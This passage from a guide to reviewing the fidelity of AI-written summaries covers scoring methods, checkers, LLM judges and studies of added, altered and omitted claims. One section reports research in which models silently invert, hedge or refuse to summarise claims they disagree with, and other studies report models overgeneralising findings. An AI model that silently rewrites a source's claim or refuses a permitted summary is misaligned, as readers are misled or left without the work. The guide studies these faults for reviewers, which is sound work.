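The claim about hospital patients in general required interpretation. Summary B has "in hospital patients" and doesn't mention the two wards, so the manager will probably apply the result to hospital patients in general. The report leaves open whether it does apply to them. If she took the phrase to mean every kind of patient, the dementia finding would contradict her reading.

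The table also lists one difference twice. "The sensors caused the drop" looks like an addition when the reviewer starts from the summary, and "the sensors may reduce falls" looks like an omission when the reviewer starts from the source. Both entries come from a single altered claim, in which the summary replaced "may reduce" with "cut" and dropped the attribution to the authors. The reviewer should combine such pairs before counting differences.

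The counts have standard names. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, compares each generated summary with one written by an expert, and the same formulas work when the source replaces the expert's summary.

Precision = claims in the summary that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

Recall = claims in the source that the summary conveys ÷ all claims in the source

Additions and altered claims lower precision, and omissions lower recall. Summary B has a precision of 2/4, or 0.5, and a recall of 1/10, or 0.1. Summaries A and C both have a precision of 1. By the strict test, A conveys two of the ten source claims in full and C conveys one, because both leave out the dates attached to the counts of falls. Recall is therefore 0.2 for A, which serves the manager well, and 0.1 for C, which misleads her. C's recall is the same as B's. Low recall is normal in a summary. The reverse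 check is useful for its list of missing claims, which the reviewer still has to sort by importance.

### How programs judge support

The oldest approach still in use relies on entailment classifiers, which estimate the probability that one passage entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Researchers had trained these models mainly on pairs of single sentences, and they did badly when given a whole document and a whole summary. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) solved much of this problem by pairing every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. In its example, a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary form a grid of 12 cells, each giving the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence.

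| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest number in each column, which represents the source's best support for that summary sentence, and averages the three: (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. The low score for the last sentence shows that it contains an unsupported claim. When the same classifier compared the two texts whole, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the source entailed the summary. A second version of SummaC uses all the numbers in each column, because relying on the highest lets a single outlier determine the result.

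This method typically fails when a summary sentence combines facts from several source sentences. The first sentence of summary C takes the wards from sentence 1 of the sensor report and the falls from sentence 2, so neither source sentence entails it alone. Laban and colleagues also tried splitting the source into two-sentence blocks, which worked about as well overall. That would fix this example, but it would not help when the facts are pages apart.

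Question answering was the main alternative at the time. A program writes questions, answers each one from the source and again from the summary, and gives a score that drops as more answers differ. FEQA takes its questions from the summary, so it looks for unsupported claims. QuestEval takes them from both texts and can detect omissions too. These programs can only find errors that their questions cover. The question "By how much did falls drop?" gets the answer 29% from both summary B and the sensor report, given some arithmetic, but the program may never generate a question about what caused the drop. The programs were also slow, handling 20 to 40 documents a minute in tests by Laban and colleagues, while SummaC handled about 430. QASemConsistency, a 2026 method that Liu and colleagues describe in *TriQua*, still uses this approach. It turns the parts of each statement into pairs of questions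 and answers.

Trained checkers are models built for this one task. *MiniCheck* takes a document and a sentence, returns a score between 0 and 1, and counts the sentence as supported if the score is above 0.5. To get examples in which a claim only just fails, its developers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim depended on two separate sentences, then rewrite them with one of the two left out. These examples taught the small model to check every fact in a sentence and to combine evidence. *MiniCheck* cost about 400 times less to run than GPT-4, but it gives no reasons, so a low score for a long sentence does not show which part is unsupported.

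More recent checkers are designed to remedy this. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that returns a label and a short written explanation. During training, they rewarded an explanation only if it enabled a weaker model to reach the correct label. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is informative, but it does not guarantee that the explanation is true. Si and colleagues note that an explanation attached to a wrong label can still be coherent, so a reviewer should check each explanation against the passage it relies on.

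Most of the 2026 studies discussed here use an LLM judge, a large language model that receives the source, instructions, and either the summary or a single claim to assess. The judge can return a label, a score, an explanation or all three. *MaxIM* has one model split the texts into claims and another check each claim. Liu and colleagues, who compared human and machine summaries in the study described earlier, used four programs that split summaries into claims and check them against outside knowledge. They also had five LLM judges score whole summaries, and left out each model's scores for its own summaries.

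In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to instruct an LLM judge, including a plain request for a verdict, a request to reason first, the guidelines given to human annotators, a checklist, and a debate between several models. In their own method, the model writes a set of questions about faithfulness and answers each with a score from 1 to 10, and a small trained program turns the scores into a verdict. They point out that judges working from a single prompt are sensitive to its wording. Two reviewers using the same model on the same summary can therefore get different verdicts if one writes "consistent with the source" and the other writes "stated in the source". Reviewers should keep the exact prompt with their results.

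It is less clear that splitting makes any of these programs more accurate. In the *MiniCheck* tests, splitting sentences into separate facts raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 of a percentage point and lowered the scores of some smaller checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also cites earlier findings that results depend on how a program splits claims, and that splitting does not reliably improve them. A strong model can apparently check several facts in one sentence without separating them first. Splitting is still useful in a fidelity review, because a verdict on a whole sentence does not identify the faulty claim.

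### The trouble with a single similarity score

Measuring how similar the two texts are in meaning would take much less work. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A program can then compare the two lists in an instant and give one similarity score for the whole summary.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested whether embedding similarity scores reflect factual agreement. Each test item had an original text, a reworded version with the same facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one example, the original described a study of particles moving outside a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changed magnesium to beryllium. A standard embedding model rated the near-copy as closer to the original than the reworded version in 99.58% of 8,327 cases, because it responded mostly to shared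 wording.

Adeola then trained the model to score the reworded version with the facts intact above the near-copy. It improved, but still scored the near-copy higher in about 70% of cases. The more revealing test used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of news articles that experts had rated for consistency with their sources. After the training, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and those ratings fell from 0.21, which was already weak, to 0.02.

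The training had rewarded texts for keeping every fact, but legitimate summaries omit most of the source. The experts gave full marks to one summary of a football story about Chelsea and the striker Yoshinori Muto, but its similarity score dropped from 0.91 to 0.45 because the article included details that the summary left out. Another summary named the right Liverpool players and manager but made false claims about one of them. The experts gave it 2 out of 5, while its similarity score rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

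The experiment covered one small embedding model, and a language model wrote the training texts without a human check, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. The underlying problem does not depend on those figures. Similarity is symmetrical, so comparing A with B gives the same result as comparing B with A, but checking a summary requires a comparison in one direction. A faithful summary should contain only claims that the source supports, though it may leave out any number of the source's claims. Harmless omissions and false statements both make the texts less alike, so a single similarity score is not enough to distinguish them.

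### Combining the results

Many programs check each claim separately but report a single score. If each claim gets 1 when the source supports it and 0 when it does not, the score is usually the minimum or the mean of these results.

Minimum = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

One unsupported claim fails the whole summary under the minimum rule, while the mean gives partial credit. Summary B has two supported claims out of four, so its minimum is 0 and its mean is 0.5. Summary C scores 1 under both rules, since neither counts omissions.

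The mean has two weaknesses. It weights all claims equally, so a summary with nine correct details and one wrong drug dose scores 0.9. It also depends on how the reviewer splits the text. If a program divided "Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year" into three claims about the amount, the unit and the period, summary B would have four supported claims out of six. Its mean would rise to 0.67, although its wording would be the same and its minimum would still be 0.

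Under the minimum rule, longer summaries are more likely to fail. Suppose a summary has ten sentences and each has a 0.98 probability of being supported, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are supported is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so about 18% of such summaries fail. With fifty sentences, about 64% fail. The mean score would average 0.98 in both cases. Real errors are not fully independent, since a system that confuses two people may get several sentences wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, fewer summaries fail for the same overall error rate.

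Mistakes by the checker add up in the same way. If a checker has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each supported sentence, about 18% of flawless ten-sentence summaries will fail. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) note in *Averaging Bias* that a single false alarm can distort the minimum far more than the mean. A reviewer who uses the minimum rule should therefore reread each flagged claim beside its source passage before failing the summary.

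## Additions and altered claims

When a claim in the summary does not match the source, the reviewer has to decide whether it is an addition or an altered claim. An addition can usually just be deleted, but an altered claim has to be corrected to match the source. "Sensors cut falls by 29%" in summary B needs both repairs, because the 29% is an addition and "cut" is an altered claim.

### What backs an addition

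Some additions need no evidence beyond the source. The 29% is one, and "the study lasted six months" would be another, since it follows from the dates. The reviewer can repeat the working and pass such claims as supported.

A correct calculation can still depend on an assumption that isn't in the source. Dividing 22 falls by two wards gives 11, but "each ward had 11 falls" is unsupported, because one ward could have had 18 and the other 4. Doubling the half-year total gives "the wards now have 44 falls a year", which assumes that the next six months will be like the last six. A checker can catch these assumptions by listing everything the calculation depends on and looking for each item in the source.

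Other additions come from the model's background knowledge. For example, a summary of the sensor report might add that falls are a common cause of injury in hospitals. This is true, but checking it requires another document, so a fidelity reviewer can only mark it as unsupported and pass it to a fact-checker. Background knowledge also goes out of date. A model that adds "no other hospital has tried such sensors" may be repeating something that was true when its training data ended.

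An explanation for lay readers gives the meaning of a term without adding a finding. A summary for patients' families might describe a controlled trial as a study that compares wards with sensors to similar wards without them, and few reviewers would object. But an explanation can settle a point that the source leaves open. The sensor report doesn't define "false alarm". If the summary explains it as an alarm that sounded while the patient was lying safely in bed, it excludes alarms for patients who had got up without falling, which the nurses may also have counted.

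An invention is a claim with no backing at all, such as "Nurses welcomed the sensors" when the report never mentions their reaction. Inventions tend to sound plausible because language models write what texts of that kind usually contain, and reports on new equipment often mention how staff reacted. The source contains neither inventions nor background knowledge, so reading it won't show which of the two an added claim is, but the claim's subject can help. General statements about hospital falls could come from many places, but a statement about these nurses could only come from this study, so if the report lacks it, the reviewer should assume the model made it up.

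### How a summary alters a claim

The altered versions below all come from sentences in the sensor report, and each stays close to the original wording or figures.

| Change | Sensor report | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or entity | Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year | Sensors cost £84,000 a ward a year |
| Association turned into cause | Falls numbered 22, against 31 in the previous six months | Sensors prevented nine falls |
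| Changed certainty | The sensors may reduce falls | The sensors reduce falls |
| Changed attribution | Nurses reported nine false alarms a shift | The authors measured nine false alarms a shift |
| Reversed meaning | The authors recommend a controlled trial before wider purchase | The authors recommend wider purchase before a controlled trial |

Wrong numbers and names are the easiest to settle, because the reviewer only has to look them up. Causal claims take more thought. The report gives one count from before the sensors arrived and one from after, which shows only an association in time. The extra staff could also explain the difference, and so could the season, since the earlier count covers July to December and the later one January to June. Chance is another possibility. If falls happened independently and at a constant rate, two half-years with 53 falls between them would differ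 by nine or more about 27% of the time. A fidelity reviewer doesn't need any of these explanations, because the report itself goes no further than "may". The reviewer only needs to look for wording that asserts a cause, such as "cut", "prevented", "led to" and "thanks to", and check whether the source asserts one.

A summary can understate the evidence as well as overstate it. The report offers weak evidence that sensors reduce falls, so "There is no evidence that sensors reduce falls" would also alter its claim, and could lead the manager to drop an idea that the authors think is worth testing.

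Readers use attribution to judge how far to trust a claim. Changing "nurses reported" to "the authors measured" suggests that a machine logged a count that probably depended on what busy staff noticed and remembered. Dropping the attribution presents someone's opinion or accusation as fact, as happened in *Time, Inc. v. Pape*.

One word can make several of these changes. In summary B, "cut" changes the cause, the certainty and the attribution, so a single correction would fix all three. Summary B also widens the result from two wards to hospital patients in general, but this belongs with the omissions because it comes from dropping a qualifier.

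### Strict and tolerant standards

Researchers disagree about whether a useful, true addition is an error. On the strict view, anything absent from the source is an error. Maynez and colleagues favoured a more tolerant view, which accepts true context if it improves the summary. The strict view is easier to apply because a reviewer needs only the source and the summary. But a reviewer who took it literally would reject the 29% and the explanation of a controlled trial along with the invented opinion of the nurses.

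FaithBench, a benchmark from 2024, was an attempt to record this disagreement instead of choosing a side. Its developers collected summaries by ten language models from eight families and asked 11 annotators to mark the doubtful passages. Most of the annotators were experts in detecting unsupported content, and half had published on it at major conferences. They could choose from these labels:

- Benign, for material that the source clearly doesn't support but that common sense, general knowledge or reasoning does, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it.
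- Questionable, for passages where the answer depends on whom one asks.
- Unwanted, for errors, with separate labels for claims that the source contradicts and claims that it merely fails to support.

The distinction between contradicted and unsupported claims is different from the one between altered claims and additions. For example, "The sensors reduce falls" alters the sensor report without contradicting it, because the report leaves open whether they do. A reviewer can use the FaithBench labels to record how a claim compares with the evidence, and "addition" or "altered claim" to record where it came from and therefore how to fix it.

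The annotators' agreement was 0.748 on the clear cases, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.58 when the comparison included the grey area of benign and questionable material. So even specialists with shared instructions often disagreed about which additions a reader would accept. This was partly because the developers had deliberately picked summaries on which existing detection programs gave conflicting results. Annotators would probably agree more often on ordinary summaries.

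The programs did much worse than the annotators. The best had a balanced accuracy of about 58%, which is the average of two rates:

Balanced accuracy = (share of faithful summaries passed + share of unfaithful summaries caught) ÷ 2

A program that passed every summary would score 50%, and so would one that guessed at random. One that passed 80% of the faithful summaries and caught 36% of the unfaithful ones would score 58%. A score of 58% is close to useless, but it comes from testing 2024 detectors on hard cases. Researchers have since tested newer LLM judges on the same collection.

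One proposal for settling the dispute is to label added context. A summary could end with "Background, not from the report: falls are a common cause of injury in hospitals." The main objection to true additions is that readers attribute everything in a summary to the source. A label next to the added sentence prevents this and still gives readers the context they wanted, so neither side has to compromise on fidelity.

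Labelling added context leaves two problems. Comparing the summary with its source can't show whether the context is true, and the choice of context can push the reader towards a decision. "Background, not from the report: a trial at another hospital found no benefit" might be accurate but still misleading if four other trials found a benefit. A reviewer can pass labelled context as faithful but should send it for a separate factual check. Simple arithmetic and plain definitions don't need a label.

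### How often summaries contain unsupported material

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported content, runs a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain it. In late 2025 it relaunched the leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long, on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

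Vectara uses a checking program to score each summary from 0 to 1, and counts any summary below 0.5 as a failure. The failure rate is the share of summaries that fail, so a summary with one unsupported detail can count the same as one with a page of invented claims. The rate does not separate additions from altered claims, or harmless context from dangerous errors. If a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the rate and separately reports the share of articles the model did summarise.

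The leaderboard also applies the strict view. Its prompt tells each model to use only the passage, and adds "Do not infer" and "Do not use your internal knowledge". A model that worked out the 29% would break these instructions. Several of the models with rates above 10% are designed to reason at length before answering, and they may draw more inferences, but the published rates don't separate reasonable inferences from inventions. Outsiders can't easily check, because the articles are not public and Vectara uses a commercial checker, HHEM-2.3, which differs from the version it has released openly.

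Models can add outside information to summaries even when told not to. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Williams instructed the models to use only information in the record and to acknowledge missing data. One annotator graded 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next lowest on the accuracy of numerical results, with 2.29. Because only one person graded a small sample, the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

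Williams also cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written medical summaries and found unsupported content in 1.47%. They judged 44% of these errors major, meaning the errors could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The 1.47% is a share of sentences rather than summaries, so it isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's much higher rate. If errors were independent, about 14% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853¹⁰).

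### When a model disagrees with its source

Some altered claims come from a model's disagreement with the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents that are identical except for the central claim, which the model is likely to accept in one and reject in the other. In one pair, a large study concludes that the Earth orbits the Sun in one document and that the Sun orbits the Earth in the other. Each document is about 264 words long and reads like an institutional report, so nothing in its style suggests it is unreliable.

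The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and smaller models that anyone can download. Each checkpoint summarised every document in one sentence, and an LLM judge sorted the summaries into eight behaviours. For 100 of the summaries, the judge's choice between faithful and unfaithful always matched the majority of five human annotators. The examples here are invented.

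| Behaviour | Example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Faithful |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts established astronomy.]" | Faithful |
| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
| Editorial labelling | "A study falsely claimed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
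| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." | Unfaithful |
| Interpretive reframing | "This satire imagines that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | Unfaithful |
| Silent inversion | "A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." | Unfaithful |

The main measure is the difference between two rates:

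Gap = faithful summaries of documents the model agrees with (%) − faithful summaries of documents it disagrees with (%)

When given a plain request for a summary, every checkpoint was more faithful to documents it agreed with than to the others, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The smallest gap belonged to an early version of Tulu-3 8B trained without safety data, which was faithful to 94.5% of the documents it agreed with and 90.7% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with only 66.7% of its summaries faithful when it disagreed. A general inability to summarise cannot explain the gaps, because the models did well on documents they agreed with. On contested political, moral and scientific questions, where the models had no firm answer, they stayed close to the source.

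Silent inversion is the most worrying of the eight behaviours, because the reader gets a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning and no warning. It is also easy to miss in a review. If a summary reverses a document's claim to say "A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun", a checker who relies on their own knowledge may pass it because the Earth does orbit the Sun. The checker has to compare the summary with the document to find the change.

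Silent inversion became far more common in Tulu-3 70B after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. In its summaries of 386 documents it disagreed with on safety topics (health and scientific misinformation and social stereotypes), inversions rose from about 24 (6.2%) to about 181 (46.9%). Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so the model had mostly learned to change the claim without signalling doubt.

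Zahraei and colleagues think the training pairs may have marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. Two experiments on a smaller model suggest that the training data played a role. Removing safety examples made the model more faithful on safety topics, by 7.5 points after preference training. Rebuilding the pairs so that the faithful summary was marked as the better answer cut the overall gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The researchers do not blame the training method itself, since another method might have produced the same result from the same pairs.

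These gaps don't measure how often summaries mislead, because refusals also count as failures. A manager who gets no summary isn't misled, since she knows she has to open the report. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 46.6% of cases and silently inverted the claim in 1.3%. A single failure rate would make this look much like the result for Tulu-3 70B, which inverted the claim in 46.9% of cases, so the researchers published the full breakdown. Vectara excludes refusals, so a refusal raises a model's failure rate in the first test but not in Vectara's.

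The judge's instructions on hedging are also stricter than a fidelity review needs. Changing "confirmed" to "claims" weakens a statement, but the instructions also count "according to the document" as hedging, which only attributes the claim to its source. Rashkin and colleagues use nearly the same phrase to test whether a claim is supported.

Seven models summarised 328 genuine social media posts containing health misinformation. With a plain request, between 37.2% and 45.7% of their summaries were unfaithful, mainly because of hedging, some of which may have been ordinary attribution. Only two of the 4,592 summaries produced across two styles of prompt silently inverted the post. The high inversion rates therefore seem to depend on documents that state a false claim firmly and in official language. A reviewer should take particular care when a formal report contains a surprising conclusion.

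### Correcting a false source

A model that changes a false claim may prevent harm. One of the test documents concludes that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. Medical advice is to put infants to sleep on their backs, which reduces the risk of sudden infant death. A parent who read a faithful summary of that document might follow it and put their infant at greater risk.

But other readers need to know what the document claims. A health official looking for dangerous advice would clear this document if the summary had silently corrected it. The parent would be safe this time but would also think the document was sound, and might trust the rest of it. Zahraei and colleagues separate requests to report what a document claims from requests for advice, and think intervention is appropriate for advice. People don't always keep the two apart, since they may, like the parent, ask for a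 summary and then act on it.

The model may also mistake a correct claim for an error. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, it often treated documents as parody or thought experiments, including some whose claims were correct but sounded odd. Even for documents with claims it should have accepted, only 42.4% of the summaries it wrote this way were faithful. A new scientific result can look like an error to a model trained before the result was published. If the model replaces it with the older view without saying so, the reader won't learn about the new result.

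A separate, visible disclaimer meets both concerns. The summary could read: "The document concludes that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Note, not from the document: medical advice is to put infants to sleep on their backs.]" The health official learns what the document claims, and the parent gets the warning. If the note is mistaken, readers still have the original claim and can check the note against it. Without the brackets and the label, a sentence beginning "However" could pass for the document's own reservation. Zahraei and colleagues count a separate disclaimer as faithful and a correction mixed into the summary as unfaithful.

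Instructions to summarise faithfully can accidentally stop a model from adding a separate note to a claim. When the researchers told 15 models to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement, most became more faithful, but five became less so. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B had often reported offensive claims about social groups with a separate note. Once the instruction ruled out notes, its faithfulness on that material dropped by 26.3 points. A better instruction would ask for the claim as written and allow a labelled note after it.

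## Omissions that change the message

An omission leaves no words in the summary to check, so the reviewer has to decide which of the source's claims the reader needs and look for each one. A list of everything missing doesn't show whether the summary changes the source's message, because most of the missing claims, even in summary A, were left out for good reason.

Checking for omissions takes more work when the source is longer. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records that averaged about 580 sentences per admission. It also cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five unsupported statements, so omissions may be more common than unsupported statements as well as harder to find.

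### What has to survive

The reviewer should list what the summary must include before reading it, because someone who reads a fluent summary first may come to accept its selection of content. Besides the main result, six kinds of content are worth listing.

- Qualifiers, such as "on two wards" or "may", limit how widely or how firmly a claim holds.
- Conditions and exceptions, such as "only if the price comes down", limit when it holds.
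- Contrary findings go against the main result.
- Limits of method give the reader a reason to doubt the result.
- Decisions and deadlines matter because a manager who doesn't know that a quote expires on 31 August can't act in time.
- Who said it matters when readers would trust the claim more, or less, if they knew.

The table applies this to the sensor report and to the manager who is deciding whether to buy sensors for more wards.

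| Sentence of the sensor report | Kind of content | Must it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two wards, January to June 2026 | Qualifier | The two wards, yes; the dates, no |
| 2. 22 falls, against 31 before | Main result | Yes |
| 3. No comparison ward | Limit of method | Yes |
| 4. Staffing rose in March | Limit of method | No, if sentence 3 survives |
| 5. No reduction for patients with dementia | Contrary finding, exception | Only if she might buy sensors for a dementia ward |
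| 6. Nurses reported nine false alarms a shift | Contrary finding, who said it | No, but a summary that gives the figure should credit the nurses |
| 7. £48,000 a ward a year | None of the six | No, since she will see a price before she buys |
| 8. Sensors may reduce falls; controlled trial before wider purchase | Qualifier, who said it, condition | The trial, yes; "may" and the authors, if the summary says that sensors work |

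A summary needs to keep the word "may" only if it keeps the claim that the word limits. Summary A can leave it out because it reports only that falls dropped after the sensors arrived, but summary B includes the claim and so needed the word.

Research findings are especially hard to shorten without changing their meaning. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that the conditions under which a finding holds are part of the finding, so a summary that omits them reports a different finding.

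Value = recovery × usability ÷ cost

Recovery is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct from the summary, cost is the attention it takes to read, and usability is whether the reader can act on it. Shortening a long summary raises its value at first, because reading it takes less attention and the reader loses little. Below a certain length, the summary omits the conditions under which its claims are valid, and its usability drops sharply. That length depends on the reader. A researcher choosing which papers to read needs only the direction of a result, while someone writing a clinical guideline needs much more. The formula is an illustration, since Spitale and Germani don't measure any of its terms.

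Spitale and Germani are most concerned about summaries that people reuse. A researcher might save a short summary made for choosing papers, and a colleague might later rely on it for a guideline. A reviewer who checked the summary against its source for the original purpose would have been right to pass it. Spitale and Germani call this a prediction, because nobody has yet followed an AI summary from its first use to its last. The possibility is still a good reason to keep the record of reader and purpose attached to the summary.

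Links to the relevant passages would let readers recover what a summary leaves out, and Spitale and Germani want AI tools to report how well their links do this. They cite a test of 14 models in which more than 94% of the links worked, but only 39% to 77% of the cited sources supported the sentence they were cited for. Links also don't help readers who won't follow them, such as the hospital manager.

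Spitale and Germani concede that many people would otherwise read nothing, and that an overstated summary may be better. The argument is weaker for the manager, because an overstated summary gives her a reason to buy that she wouldn't have if she had read nothing.

### Findings that lose their limits

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often summaries of research lose these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading medical and general science journals.

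Two coders classified each text's conclusions as restricted or generalised. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did any of the following, shown here with invented sentences about the sensors.

- It applied the result to a whole category, without a number or a word like "some" ("sensors are effective").
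- It put a past result into the present tense ("falls drop on wards with sensors").
- It recommended an action ("hospitals should fit sensors").

One abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

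Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The next table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained one. Its first four rows are the older models, and a dash marks a combination that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
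| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to do worse. The trend was clearest in the LLaMA family, where the number rose from 51 to 89. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo when given a plain request. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may reward confident, widely applicable answers, though they didn't test this. They ran the newer models in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of them.

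Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Such instructions don't always backfire, since Zahraei and colleagues found that most models became more faithful when told to report only what the document states. That instruction is more specific than a warning against inaccuracies, which leaves the model to work out what counts as one. The two studies also measured different faults. In the 2025 tests, lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, was more dependable than asking for accuracy. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

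For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together had 4.85 times the experts' odds of producing a generalised conclusion, which does not mean that they produced one 4.85 times as often.

Odds = share with a generalised conclusion ÷ share without one

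If 20% of the expert summaries had contained such a generalisation, their odds would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries. That is a large increase, but less than a threefold one. The phrase "nearly five times more likely" appears in the study's abstract, and Spitale and Germani repeat it. Many readers will take it to mean five times as many. The experts were also writing for other doctors. Press officers, who want attention for their university's research, might have generalised more.

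Grawitch makes the most direct criticism in a blog post, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. He argues that the coding detects changes of wording but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. He points out that abstracts are unusually cautious and that the discussion sections of the same articles often generalise far more. Readers also expect some interpretation in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee did say that they had not assessed whether any generalisation was justified.

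If the model received only the abstract, a fidelity review should check the summary against the abstract. If the model received the whole article, the reviewer also has to look for support in the discussion section. But Grawitch is right that counting present-tense conclusions doesn't measure how many readers were misled. The coding would also work poorly on summaries of the sensor report. In summary B's "Sensors cut falls by 29%", "cut" could be past or present, so a coder would have to guess. Summary C would pass because it describes a past result on two wards. Its fault is that it omits a fact, and the coding was not designed to find omissions.

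Grawitch also used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The generalisations did not reliably appear in the summaries. He calls this an anecdotal check, and one article is not enough to show that the problem has gone away.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, answers part of the criticism by testing whether the wording matters. It used single sentences rather than summaries, so it doesn't replicate the earlier result. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 18 research conclusions (a general statement, one in the past tense and one with a hedge) and showed them to 432 people and two language models. On a five-point scale of how widely the result applied, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than general statements, and hedged versions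 scored 0.30 lower. The wording therefore slightly changes how widely people think a result applies.

ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the general statements as broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as less broad than laypeople did. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a finding, 64% of people chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the general statement without a qualifier in 52% of its answers, often because it would be easier for non-experts to use. This preference could help explain why qualifiers disappear from summaries.

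### Checking a list of key facts

Finding a missing fact requires more than coding the wording. The most direct method is completeness scoring, in which an LLM judge or an entailment classifier checks a summary against a list of key facts and marks each fact as present or missing. The score is recall, the proportion of listed facts marked present.

FineSurE is a well-known evaluator from 2024 that uses language models. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) groups it with other methods, several of them newer, that look for expected content in a summary through fact matching, question answering, entailment or a model's judgement.

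For the hospital manager, the list could contain three facts: falls dropped from 31 to 22 on two wards, there was no comparison ward, and the authors want a controlled trial before wider purchase. Summary A scores 3/3 and summary C 1/3. Summary B scores 0, or 1/3 if the judge accepts "29%" without a mention of the two wards. The pyramid method gave C 0.86 because it compared C only with the best summary of the same length, whereas completeness scoring compares C with everything the manager needs.

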